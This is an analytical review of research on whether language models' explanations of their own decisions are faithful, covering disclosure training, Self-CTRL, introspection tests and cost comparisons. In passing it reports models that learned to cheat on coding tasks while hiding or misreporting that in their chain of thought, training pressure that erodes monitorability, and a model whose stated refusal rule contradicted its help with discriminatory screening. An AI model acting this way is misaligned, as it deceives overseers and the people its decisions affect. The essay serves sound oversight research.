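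But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to explain their decisions, the explanations usually didn't mention the influences that the models could now detect. They were often generic, such as a statement that the word had no effect on the decision. Cheah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches models to detect these influences but not to disclose them.

This is true of their experiment, but it may have more to do with the form of the training than with fine-tuning itself. A model trained on one-word answers is unlikely to learn to write its explanations differently. Hase and Potts also trained on written examples, which taught disclosure very well because they were complete chains of thought that included the admission.

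The paper's text and tables give different scores for the fine-tuned models on opinions. The text gives them the same scores as the rewarded models, 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen, but in the tables only the rewarded models have those scores. The tables give 0.592 for the fine-tuned Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama's score is unclear. The tables list 0.271 for the version labeled as trained on opinions and 0.623 for the one labeled as trained on random words. On random words, the version labeled as trained on opinions scores far higher. The two labels have probably been swapped, in which case the right score on opinions is 0.623.

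### How far the reward for mentions generalizes

The tables for the rewarded models show Phi-CCT before and after training, with each model tested on the type of insertion it trained on. The last column covers two datasets that the models didn't see in training, one about common sense and one that requires several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Insertion | New questions, familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
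|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

On familiar datasets, the reward worked for both models and both types of insertion. On unfamiliar datasets, generalization with opinions was excellent for Qwen and modest for Llama, but with random words both models scored close to zero. Cheah and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing the generalization across datasets as consistent.

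Opinions are probably easier because they come from a short list of templates and always recommend a wrong answer. If the model's answer matches the teacher's, the teacher most likely swayed it, so a model can learn to mention the teacher whenever the two answers match. An outsider who reads the question and the answer could apply the same rule. The model has no comparable shortcut for a word like "secretly", which may be why the skill didn't transfer.

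Cheah and colleagues emphasize one case of transfer between the two types. They report that Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on opinions. They take this as a hint that the model had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure, since arbitrary adverbs have nothing in common with teachers' opinions. In the table, however, 0.178 is the score of the model trained on opinions and tested on random words. The model trained on random words scored 0.057 on opinions, hardly different from the untrained model's 0.038. If the table is right, there is still some transfer, but it is from opinions to random words, and the argument about arbitrary adverbs no longer applies. Qwen showed no transfer in that direction (0.208 after training, 0.210 before).

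The influence labels may also be out of date, because Cheah and colleagues computed them once, from the untrained model, and kept them throughout. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that the trained model's decisions may have drifted toward the old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. They didn't measure how much the decisions changed.

The paper is also unclear about which decisions the final scores refer to. One part says the evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, and another says it uses the original model's. If it uses the original model's, a high score would show that the trained model can describe the original model. Guo and colleagues' results with old labels give some reason for optimism if the behavior hasn't changed much. Hase and Potts avoid the problem by running the model again before each round of training.

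### Making general descriptions and behavior agree

An auditor might prefer a rule that covers a whole class of decisions to an explanation of each one. *Self-CTRL* trains models to state such rules. In one session, the model describes how it handles a certain type of request. In another, it handles a request of that type. Neither session includes the text of the other. A scoring function $\phi$ (unrelated to the correlation above) then measures how well the description $e$ fits the behavior $y$, and training minimizes

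$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\Big[\big(\lambda\log p(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\log p(e\mid q)\big)\,\phi(e,y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $q$ is the question that asks for the description, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. The score $\phi$ acts as a fixed weight, so text that fits well becomes more likely.

The number $\lambda$ determines whether training changes the model's descriptions, its behavior, or both. At 0, training changes only the descriptions, so they become more accurate accounts of what the model already does. At 1, it changes only the behavior, and the model starts to follow its stated rules. At 0.5, it changes both. Because the same weights produce the descriptions and the behavior, training at 0 or 1 also includes a penalty that keeps the untargeted one roughly the same.

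The researchers first tested this on a task in which they could calculate the score exactly. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Asked to flip a coin, the model writes a string of heads and tails. Asked to describe the coin, it writes a short program that states the probability. For a description $\hat p$ and a string of $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the score is

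$$\phi=\frac{h\log \hat p+t\log(1-\hat p)}{h+t}.$$

If the model flips 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is highest when the stated probability matches the model's own flips, and the formula doesn't use the true probability.

During the initial fine-tuning, the model learned both to flip and to describe 50 of the coins, but only to flip the other 50. The researchers then used the consistency reward on 40 of the flip-only coins and left the remaining ten untouched. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect descriptions, 0 for descriptions no better than guessing the average for every coin, and negative for worse ones. For the 40 coins, $R^2$ between the stated probability and the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For the ten untouched coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model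 that had received correct descriptions of the 40 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten, so the reward apparently worked as well as correct descriptions, though a comparison on only ten coins can't be very precise.

### Rules about refusing requests

In the second experiment, the model explained its behavior in ordinary language. *Self-CTRL* sorts requests that test a model's safety rules into ten categories, such as privacy and discrimination. The model states in two or three sentences what it will and won't write for such requests, and separately responds to one of them. No formula can score how well the two match, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the same model, four instructed to follow a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. Each judges whether the response complies with the stated rule. Because their instructions differ, the jurors should agree only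 when the rule is precise.

In one request, a user asks the model to look through applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and point out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle. The untrained model states that it won't write anything that promotes discrimination, then agrees to help, and the jury gives it a consistency score of zero. After behavior training, the model refuses. After explanation training, it still agrees, but its stated rule now excludes only things like recipes for explosives. Both trained versions get a perfect consistency score. A developer would prefer the version that refuses. The other version's rule at least describes its behavior more accurately than the untrained model's did, although a reader might not guess from it that the model would screen applicants this way.

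The next table compares the three kinds of training. The first column of figures is the normalized simulatability gain on 400 borderline requests, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulator. For the second, Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that the model will refuse according to that rule, and the column shows how often the model did refuse them. The last column is the success rate of attempts to get harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

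| Training | Simulatability gain | Predicted refusals that came true | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | 92% | Somewhat below 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behavior only | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

A gain of 0.81 is far higher than any that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured in untrained models. Without seeing a rule, Gemini predicted about 73% of the responses correctly. The reported gains imply that the untrained model's rules lowered this to roughly 71%, while the retrained model's rules raised it to about 95%.

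The rise from 36% to 92% is less impressive, because Gemini based its test requests on the rule. The retrained rules mostly name extreme harms, such as instructions for identity theft or for engineering a deadly virus. Almost any safe model will refuse those, so a rule that names only them is easy to confirm. The 400 borderline requests are a better test, since they were the same for every rule. Even on those, much of the gain could come from learning only that this model refuses very little except extreme requests. That would be true and useful, but it wouldn't explain in detail how the model decides.

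Behavior training made the model safer without making its rules more useful for prediction. One reason is that the rules stayed vague, so obeying them made the model more cautious in general, which Gemini could predict without the rules (78.5% of the time, compared with 73%). It's also unclear whether the rules contributed to the change in behavior. The researchers rewarded a control model for responses it would itself endorse, without reference to any rule, and it did slightly better at refusing the requests that it would refuse according to its rules.

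The jury did not prevent empty rules by itself. In early attempts, the models tended to report the same principle, something like "be safe", for every category. Such a principle is consistent with almost any behavior and predicts nothing. The researchers avoided this by making the categories more distinct and asking for concrete criteria instead of principles. They had also hoped the jurors would predict the response from the rule, as in the coin experiment. But the jurors' probabilities hardly varied, so the researchers instead had to ask them whether the response complied with the rule. A response can comply with an almost empty rule, and the researchers consider this change the biggest limitation of the method.

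Results were much weaker with Qwen3 8B, which complied with nearly every request in the training data. If a model never refuses, a vague rule about refusals fits its behavior as well as a precise one, so both earn the same reward. The researchers advise including enough requests on each side of the distinction a rule is supposed to make. Cheah and colleagues took a similar precaution by balancing influential insertions with harmless ones.

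OpenAI has tried a related approach called "confessions" (Joglekar et al., December 2025). After giving its normal answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward. A confession might reveal misconduct, such as cheating on a programming task, but it isn't designed to explain what caused a particular answer, such as calling a film review positive.

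## Whether a better score means a truer explanation

A reward for explanations that match a model's behavior doesn't depend on the computation that produced the answer. If the explanations match more often after training, they may have become truer, but the match can also improve for other reasons.

### Agreement between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that behavioral tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests compare outputs without examining the process that produced them. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model might produce its answers and its explanations through separate pathways that happen to agree.

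Suppose a chatbot calls a review positive whenever the review mentions acting, but has learned to explain its answers by citing the strongest praise in the text. If every test review that mentions acting also praises it, the explanations will look good, because deleting "the acting is superb" changes the answer, as the explanation implies. The problem would show only in a review that praises the photography and calls the acting wooden. The chatbot would cite the photography, even though it called the review positive because it mentioned acting.

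Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test. This is weaker evidence than the argument itself, because a test that inserts words and a test that puts mistakes into the reasoning check different requirements, and an explanation could meet one but not the other. But it does mean that a good score on one test is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

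Their own measure, CC-SHAP, goes a small step further. It compares which input words contributed to the answer with which contributed to the explanation, using Shapley values. The Shapley value of word $j$ in a text of $n$ words is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other words and $v(S)$ is the probability of the output when the model receives only the words in $S$. Take the two-word review "superb acting", and suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with no words, 0.90 with "superb", 0.60 with "acting" and 0.94 with both. Adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.40 when it comes first and by 0.34 when it comes second, so its value is 0.37. The value of "acting" is 0.07. CC-SHAP does the same for each word of the explanation. If the explanation depended mainly on "acting", the two patterns would differ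 and the score would be low.

Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either. A model has to draw on the word "superb" to quote it in an explanation, so the patterns for the answer and the explanation can match even if the model used the word differently when it answered.

The main reply to their argument is that users only need to predict the model's behavior. An auditor who wants to know whether a different religion would have changed a loan decision can use any explanation that predicts this correctly, whatever happened inside the model. This seems right for inputs like the ones in the test. If an explanation predicted the model's behavior on every possible input, she would have few questions left. But a test covers only a sample, and two processes that agree on the sample can lead to different decisions on unusual applications, where she most needs the explanation.

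One of Hase and Potts' examples shows that an explanation can predict a model's answers well and still leave it uncertain how the model reached them. A woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving for the morning, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then states that it will defer to the user and answers "no". Without the user's opinion it does answer "yes", so the explanation leads to the right prediction. But the instructions for rewriting the training examples prescribe this same order, with the model's own judgment first and the deference second. The model may have judged the case and then deferred, or it may have recognized a familiar kind of cue and followed a template.

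### Recalling a fact or observing a process

A model can also describe itself correctly without observing anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a chatbot that calls itself a transformer-based language model. This is accurate, but the chatbot learned the description in training and didn't inspect its own architecture. Lindsey therefore requires more than accuracy before calling a self-report introspective:

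- It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different.
- The model must not have inferred it from its own earlier outputs.
- It must come from an internal representation of the state, and not merely translate the state into words. A model with an urge to write "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered the urge beforehand.

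To test this, Lindsey added patterns of numbers that represent a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal states of Claude models. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the correct report can't be obtained from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation about another representation. A sentiment classifier derives its answer from its internal states, but nobody thinks this makes it introspective. Similarly, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered"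 whenever some internal number exceeded a limit could often be right without monitoring anything in this second-order sense.

Singh and colleagues then repeated three studies that had reported positive results. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model had to sort sentences about everyday conduct by a property of its own internal states, which it could learn only from labeled examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them in context. When they redefined the property so that it was unrelated to ethics, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

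In the second study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 46% and 50%. Neither study therefore establishes that models have privileged access.

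Lindsey's experiment does meet that condition, because nothing in the prompt reveals whether the researchers have injected a concept. Singh and colleagues ask instead what the models detected. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

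The case against the first two studies is strong, but the third retest is less decisive. It didn't include the Claude models that Lindsey used, which outsiders can't modify. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might notice an unusual state without knowing where it came from. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence and also name a concept that the researchers had injected over the same words, which suggests that they don't simply confuse injected concepts with the text.

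Small models have a cruder problem. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 settings, this effect correlated at 0.999 with the apparent detection of injected thoughts. Lindsey checked for the same bias in Claude and didn't find it. Hahami and colleagues then asked models which of ten sentences contained the injection, which a bias toward "yes" can't help them answer. Training on such examples raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-weight Llama model from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

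Models can therefore learn to report something about their internal states, but it is doubtful that they learned anything more general. Hahami and colleagues report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. However, the best average score on that task was 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In assessing studies of trained self-reports, Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the condition of privileged access. They don't accept that it meets the second condition, because running through an answer internally involves no second-order representation. They say Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing from the input but didn't rule out stored descriptions. They conclude that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, but they don't conclude that models lack it.

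The second condition seems stricter than faithfulness requires. If a model finds out how it would answer by rehearsing the answer, its report depends on the process it describes, so an auditor has no reason to care that the model never represented its own representations.

Recall is a more serious problem. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary first or second words. The training never asked the model about itself, but afterward it was better at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?" Naphade and colleagues count this as learning to introspect, but the model could equally have learned to associate each question with a word, which would be enough both to respond with that word and to predict it. They also found that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. General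 knowledge alone can't easily explain that result, but this kind of association is compatible with it.

A model that recalls a stored description of its habits can still be wrong about a particular decision, even if the description is accurate. If it has learned that it gives a lot of weight to debt, it will tend to cite debt even for an application where the applicant's religion made the difference. The best evidence against pure recall comes from experiments by Binder's and Guo's groups, which changed models' behavior and found that the models' reports matched the new behavior more often than the old.

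### When the behavior moves toward the explanation

An explanation can also become more consistent with a model's behavior because the behavior changed. One version of *Self-CTRL* changes the behavior on purpose. Cheah and colleagues can't rule out such a change, because they kept using influence labels from the untrained model.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender wants to know why its model rejected certain applicants last year. If training has since changed how the model decides, the new explanations may be useless for understanding those rejections, even if they are faithful to the new model. It is also a fault if the model's behavior gets worse. Training could make a model easier to explain by making it always defer to professors, or ignore details of an application that it used to handle sensibly.

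But a developer who wants a model to follow its stated rules will be pleased if it starts doing so. Learn-to-faithfully-explain likewise changes the model until a chosen kind of explanation is true of it. The same could happen even in the donut example. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so training it to write "I will defer to the user" might make that sentence one cause of the answer.

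Hase and Potts can partly check for this with the simulator that doesn't see the chain of thought. By this standard, better reasoning text accounts for the improvement in six of the eight comparisons with gpt-oss-120b, including all four with cues. The two exceptions, both with generic questions, may be related to how Hase and Potts kept behavior stable. They added 80% of the changed questions to the training data in the experiments with cues, but only 20% in those with generic questions.

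The check would miss changes that leave the answers equally predictable, as might happen if a model started following one cue and stopped following another. A more direct measurement would keep the decisions and explanations from before training, then score the old explanations against the new decisions and the new explanations against the old decisions. Suppose the old explanations fit 60 of the old model's 100 decisions, and the new explanations fit 90 of the new model's. If the new explanations also fit about 90 of the *old* decisions, the explanations have improved. If the old explanations fit about 90 of the *new* decisions, the behavior has changed to match them. Both could happen to some extent, and then the two scores would show how much each contributed.

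Testing this requires decisions that training never rewarded, since a model could change its behavior only on the kinds of inputs likely to be tested. Someone also has to look at the decisions that changed to judge whether the change is welcome.

### Pressure on the reasoning text

Hase and Potts train directly on the chain of thought, which some developers try to avoid. Companies monitor chains of thought for misconduct, but this can catch only the intentions that a model writes down. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing about them.

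OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, so the language models that score another model's work aren't supposed to be given its reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* repeats this policy and discloses that some of these graders were accidentally given the reasoning during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading pressure would make the reasoning less useful. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw an early draft, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

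Such accidents have happened at more than one company. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem, but that praise turned out to be premature. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates how well monitors can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

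This objection applies only partly to rewards for disclosure. Penalizing admissions gives a model a reason not to make them, but Hase and Potts reward true admissions and penalize omissions, so a model can't improve its score by hiding an influence that the test covers. The model also can't easily develop a private code with the simulator, as selectors do with a predictor when the two are trained together, because the simulator is an ordinary language model that doesn't learn during the process.

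Nothing rewards the model for mentioning influences that the test doesn't cover. Readers who have seen it admit to following professors may assume that any influence it doesn't mention had no effect. The failure to generalize to cues that argue against an option is a reason to worry about this.

Hase and Potts also did not combine the method with ordinary training that rewards correct answers, so the combination is untested. If a model learns to admit that it cheated on a programming task, and a grader elsewhere in training lowers its score because of the admission, the two rewards will conflict, and nobody knows which would have the stronger effect.

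Cheah and colleagues, *Self-CTRL* and OpenAI's "confessions" apply training pressure to a separate explanation, so nobody has to grade the chain of thought. I expect this to be safer, but it isn't completely safe, because the same weights produce both the explanation and the chain of thought.

Some early evidence suggests that reasoning can become misleading even when no one grades it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The written reasoning stopped matching what the model did in a training run with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original outputs, but still matched in a run without the penalty. Perhaps the penalty discouraged the model from writing about cheating, since the original model would rarely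 have done so. Golechha and colleagues call the work preliminary, and a comparison of two runs can't show much. Guo and colleagues found that a similar penalty helped explanations keep up with behavior, but they applied it to the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

Behavioral scores can't distinguish a report that depends on the process it describes from one that merely matches it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau look for this difference inside the network. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behavior, and grounded if the process behind the behavior also causes the report. Their use of "faithful" is close to what Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency.

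They use Plunkett and colleagues' task, in which a model learns fictional characters' random preferences from the characters' choices. Their main model is Qwen3 32B. They keep its weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Unlike in the earlier study's second stage, they never train the model to report the preferences.

The model learned to make the intended choices long before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models also learned to make the intended choices but never learned to describe them accurately, and the reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

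Atkinson and colleagues suspect that it matters where the model stores the information. When they removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, the later version of the model depended on layers five or six positions earlier than the first version did. A preference stored early may be available to the parts of the model that already put things into words. In support of this, they found that a 14-billion-weight model reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. Training only the later layers didn't help.

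For the main test, the researchers trained another tiny adapter on each version of the 32-billion-parameter model, for a character that neither version had seen. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs. In each pair, both models chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately.

They then estimated how much each component of the tiny adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. To do this, they turned the adapter up gradually from zero and attributed the resulting changes in the output to the components. This gives two lists of numbers, $a$ for choosing and $b$ for reporting, which they compare by

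$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

If three components contribute 4, 1 and 0 to choosing and 3, 2 and 0 to reporting, the cosine similarity is 0.94. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4 to reporting, the similarity is 0.06.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, the contributions to both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

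Because these contributions are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

The experiments are considerably restricted, since each preference is a weighted sum of five attributes, the relevant knowledge sits in an adapter, and the similarity test covers one family of models. The method also distinguishes groups of models better than individual models. Scores varied a lot among the faithful models (a standard deviation of 0.26), so a low score is weak evidence that any one model is unfaithful.

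Some of the gap might also come from other differences between the two versions, because every faithful model in the comparison builds on the later version and every unfaithful one on the earlier version. The earlier version reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others. Within that version, Atkinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.197 between similarity and accuracy, which they describe as "a sign of life". Similarity therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

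If the result holds elsewhere, it would address Parcalabescu and Frank's worry about separate pathways, which more test questions can't fully remove. It might also identify what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, a model whose reports are accurate even though they don't depend on the process they describe. Such a model would pass every behavioral test until its behavior changed while its reports stayed the same.

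An internal check can't replace the behavioral ones. A model's choice and its report can share components without the report being true, because the model could use the same preference to make the choice and to misdescribe it. Atkinson and colleagues could interpret their similarity scores only because they already knew from the models' choices which reports were accurate.

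## What each strategy costs

A lender that wants faithful explanations of its model's decisions has to consider access to the model, the resources needed to train it, produce each explanation and check the explanations, and any loss of accuracy in the decisions. Measurable faithfulness has its own column in the table because it takes few resources to train for but can take a great many to use.

| Cost | Learn-to-faithfully-explain | Measurable faithfulness | Elicited self-explanation | Trained self-explanation |
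|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, unless a stand-in model will do | Weights | A chat interface | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Training | A selector and a predictor | One modified fine-tuning run | None | Hours to days in small published runs |
| Each explanation | One pass of the selector | One pass per word, or up to hundreds of thousands for a full search | The extra text | The extra text |
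| Checking | A separately trained evaluator | Masked inputs only | Thousands of predictions by other models | The same, plus checks during training |
| Task accuracy | Some loss if the predictor replaces the original model | No loss on 16 datasets | May change, by an unclear amount | Usually 1–2 points in one study, unmeasured in another |

A "pass" here means running one input through a network once.

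### Access and training

Prompting requires only the ability to send text to a model. Training usually requires the weights, though Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI doesn't publish. A fine-tuning service that accepts only written examples would not support every method. Hase and Potts' training objective also pushes the model away from bad chains of thought, so a customer of such a service would have to train on good ones alone, which worked less well. L2X can work with only the original model's output probabilities, if the interface supplies them, but the words it marks then explain a substitute model rather than the original.

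Masked fine-tuning has to happen before deployment. Madsen and colleagues consider this a significant limitation because developers tend to think about explanations only after they have built a model. Otherwise, the training takes little compute. On a single V100, an older data-center chip, fine-tuning the 125-million-weight model took between 6 minutes and 6 hours 39 minutes per dataset. The total for all 16 datasets was about 31 hours, or 71 hours for the larger model. Madsen and colleagues report that masking required up to about twice as many passes through the training data but didn't affect the total time, which is odd unless their ordinary training runs also continued for the maximum number of passes they allowed.

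Training self-explanations takes more computation because the model has to write many explanations and something has to score them. Hase and Potts usually ask the simulator for each prediction three times and take the majority answer, so one round on 1,000 training questions with cues takes 2,000 answers from the model and 6,000 from the simulator. Each chain of thought that fails can then require up to ten rewrites, which the simulator also has to check.

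Rewriting is still much faster than pure reinforcement learning. With gpt-oss-120b, it raised G-mean, the monitoring score, to 78% in two hours, while pure reinforcement learning took more than ten. That result is for cues, where nearly every rewrite succeeds. For the generic questions, success reached only 70% to 80% even after ten attempts, so Hase and Potts also sampled 16 chains of thought per question. The time advantage may therefore be smaller there.

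Anyone can run a small version of the experiment in 2.5 hours for about $6.25. It trains gpt-oss-20b for two rounds on 800 questions, and in a single run it raised G-mean from 0.47 to 0.82. The cost is low partly because the method trains only a small set of added weights. The price excludes labor, and a developer would probably need several runs, since the main experiments used five for each setting.

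Cheah and colleagues needed about 60 hours per model on one 3090 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Each run generates 96,000 explanations, 16 for each of 6,000 questions. They used models no larger than 8 billion weights so that training would fit on a single card. The difference between 60 hours and two hours is weak evidence of which method is more efficient, since the hardware, models and tasks were all different.

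They also had to build a new dataset for every combination of model and task. Balancing the data adds work. If one insertion in ten changes the answer, finding 3,000 influential insertions takes about 30,000 attempts, each requiring the model to answer a question. A lender that switches to a different model would have to start again. After a small update, the lender might be able to keep the old data. Guo and colleagues found that labels from a similar model also worked, though they were fine-tuning on written examples rather than using a reward.

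### Producing each explanation

A selector takes time to train, but it can then mark the important words in a text in one pass. Methods that estimate importance from scratch need many passes for each text. Exact Shapley values for a text of $d$ words require $2^d$ passes, which is infeasible for a 231-word film review. The usual shortcut adds the words one at a time in $m$ random orders and averages each word's effect. This takes $md+1$ passes, or 2,773 for the same review with 12 orders.

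Developers can avoid most of this cost by training another network to predict what the slow method would give. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, call such a network an amortized explainer, because the cost of training is spread over all its later uses. Suppose the slow method takes $c$ passes per text and the developer runs it on $N$ texts to create training data. If each later explanation takes one pass, the total cost of $n$ explanations equals that of the slow method when

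$$Nc+n=nc,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{Nc}{c-1}\approx N.$$

If the developer trains on 10,000 reviews, the network starts to save computation overall after about 10,000 new explanations, ignoring the computation needed to fit the network. A bank that explains every decision will soon pass that point, but a court that needs twenty explanations never will. This formula doesn't apply to L2X, which doesn't copy a slower method, but training L2X also takes a fixed amount of computation that is worthwhile only if people use the selector often enough.

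An amortized explainer can also fail to reproduce the results of the method it imitates. In one example, a model classified a pizza restaurant review as negative. The slow method highlighted "not amazing", but the amortized explainer highlighted "Better than" instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore estimate which fast explanations are likely to be poor and combine those with slower ones. If a fifth of the 231-word reviews need the slower treatment, the average review takes about 1 + 0.2 × 2,773, or 556 passes, compared with 2,773 for the slow method alone and one for the amortized explainer alone.

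The search that Madsen and colleagues use to find the most faithful explanation takes far more computation. The number of passes through the model grows roughly as $B\cdot T^2$, where $T$ is the number of words and $B$ is the number of candidates kept at each step, which they set to ten. A 231-word review needs about 530,000 passes, though many are redundant. At 1,000 passes a second, one explanation could take almost nine minutes. They didn't attempt the search on their datasets of long film reviews and medical records. Masking one word at a time takes only 232 passes for the same review and was nearly as faithful as the search on the two datasets discussed earlier.

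These counts also understate the difference between small and large models, because a pass through a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes far more computation than one through a small classifier. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the computation required limits the use of methods such as LIME on models of that size. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's answers on many altered inputs.

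Users pay for the extra text in a self-explanation. The model runs once for each word or part of a word, so a 100-word explanation takes somewhat more than 100 runs, though each run can reuse earlier work. Training can change an explanation's length. Pure reinforcement learning lengthened Hase and Potts' chains of thought, while Cheah and colleagues' models learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations save money, but Cheah and colleagues warn that they may leave out context that human reviewers need.

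### Who pays for checking

A chatbot user can get an explanation for a fraction of a cent, but finding out whether such explanations are faithful is a much larger job. To measure simulatability gain, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used 7,000 pairs of questions and five simulators, each of which predicted the model's answer with and without the explanation:

$$7{,}000\times5\times2=70{,}000\text{ predictions.}$$

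That number is for one model, and the total for all 18 is 1.26 million. The model under test also has to answer both questions in each pair, which takes up to 14,000 answers, though fewer in practice because some questions appear in several pairs. None of this requires access to weights, so the study could include closed models.

A lender can use a smaller test. Suppose it tests 500 pairs with one simulator, and the explanations correct 15% of the predictions and spoil 6%. The gain is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, which is enough to show that the explanations help. With 7,000 pairs, the margin would be about 1 point, which researchers need to compare models with similar scores. The smaller test takes 1,000 predictions and up to 1,000 answers, but its result depends on the choice of simulator.

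The number of model decisions needed rises again if the lender wants to find influences that the explanations omit. Arcuschin and colleagues' result for religion covered 2,500 loan applications. With two versions of each application, testing one feature would take about 5,000 decisions, and testing ten would take about 50,000.

Prompting therefore saves work mainly for people who don't need to trust the answer. The company that provides the chatbot can leave the checking to its customers. Every lender that relies on the explanations then has to check them itself or accept them unchecked, and has to repeat any checks when the provider changes the model. Explanations from a model trained for faithfulness also need checking, because a model that has learned to mention some influences may still leave out others.

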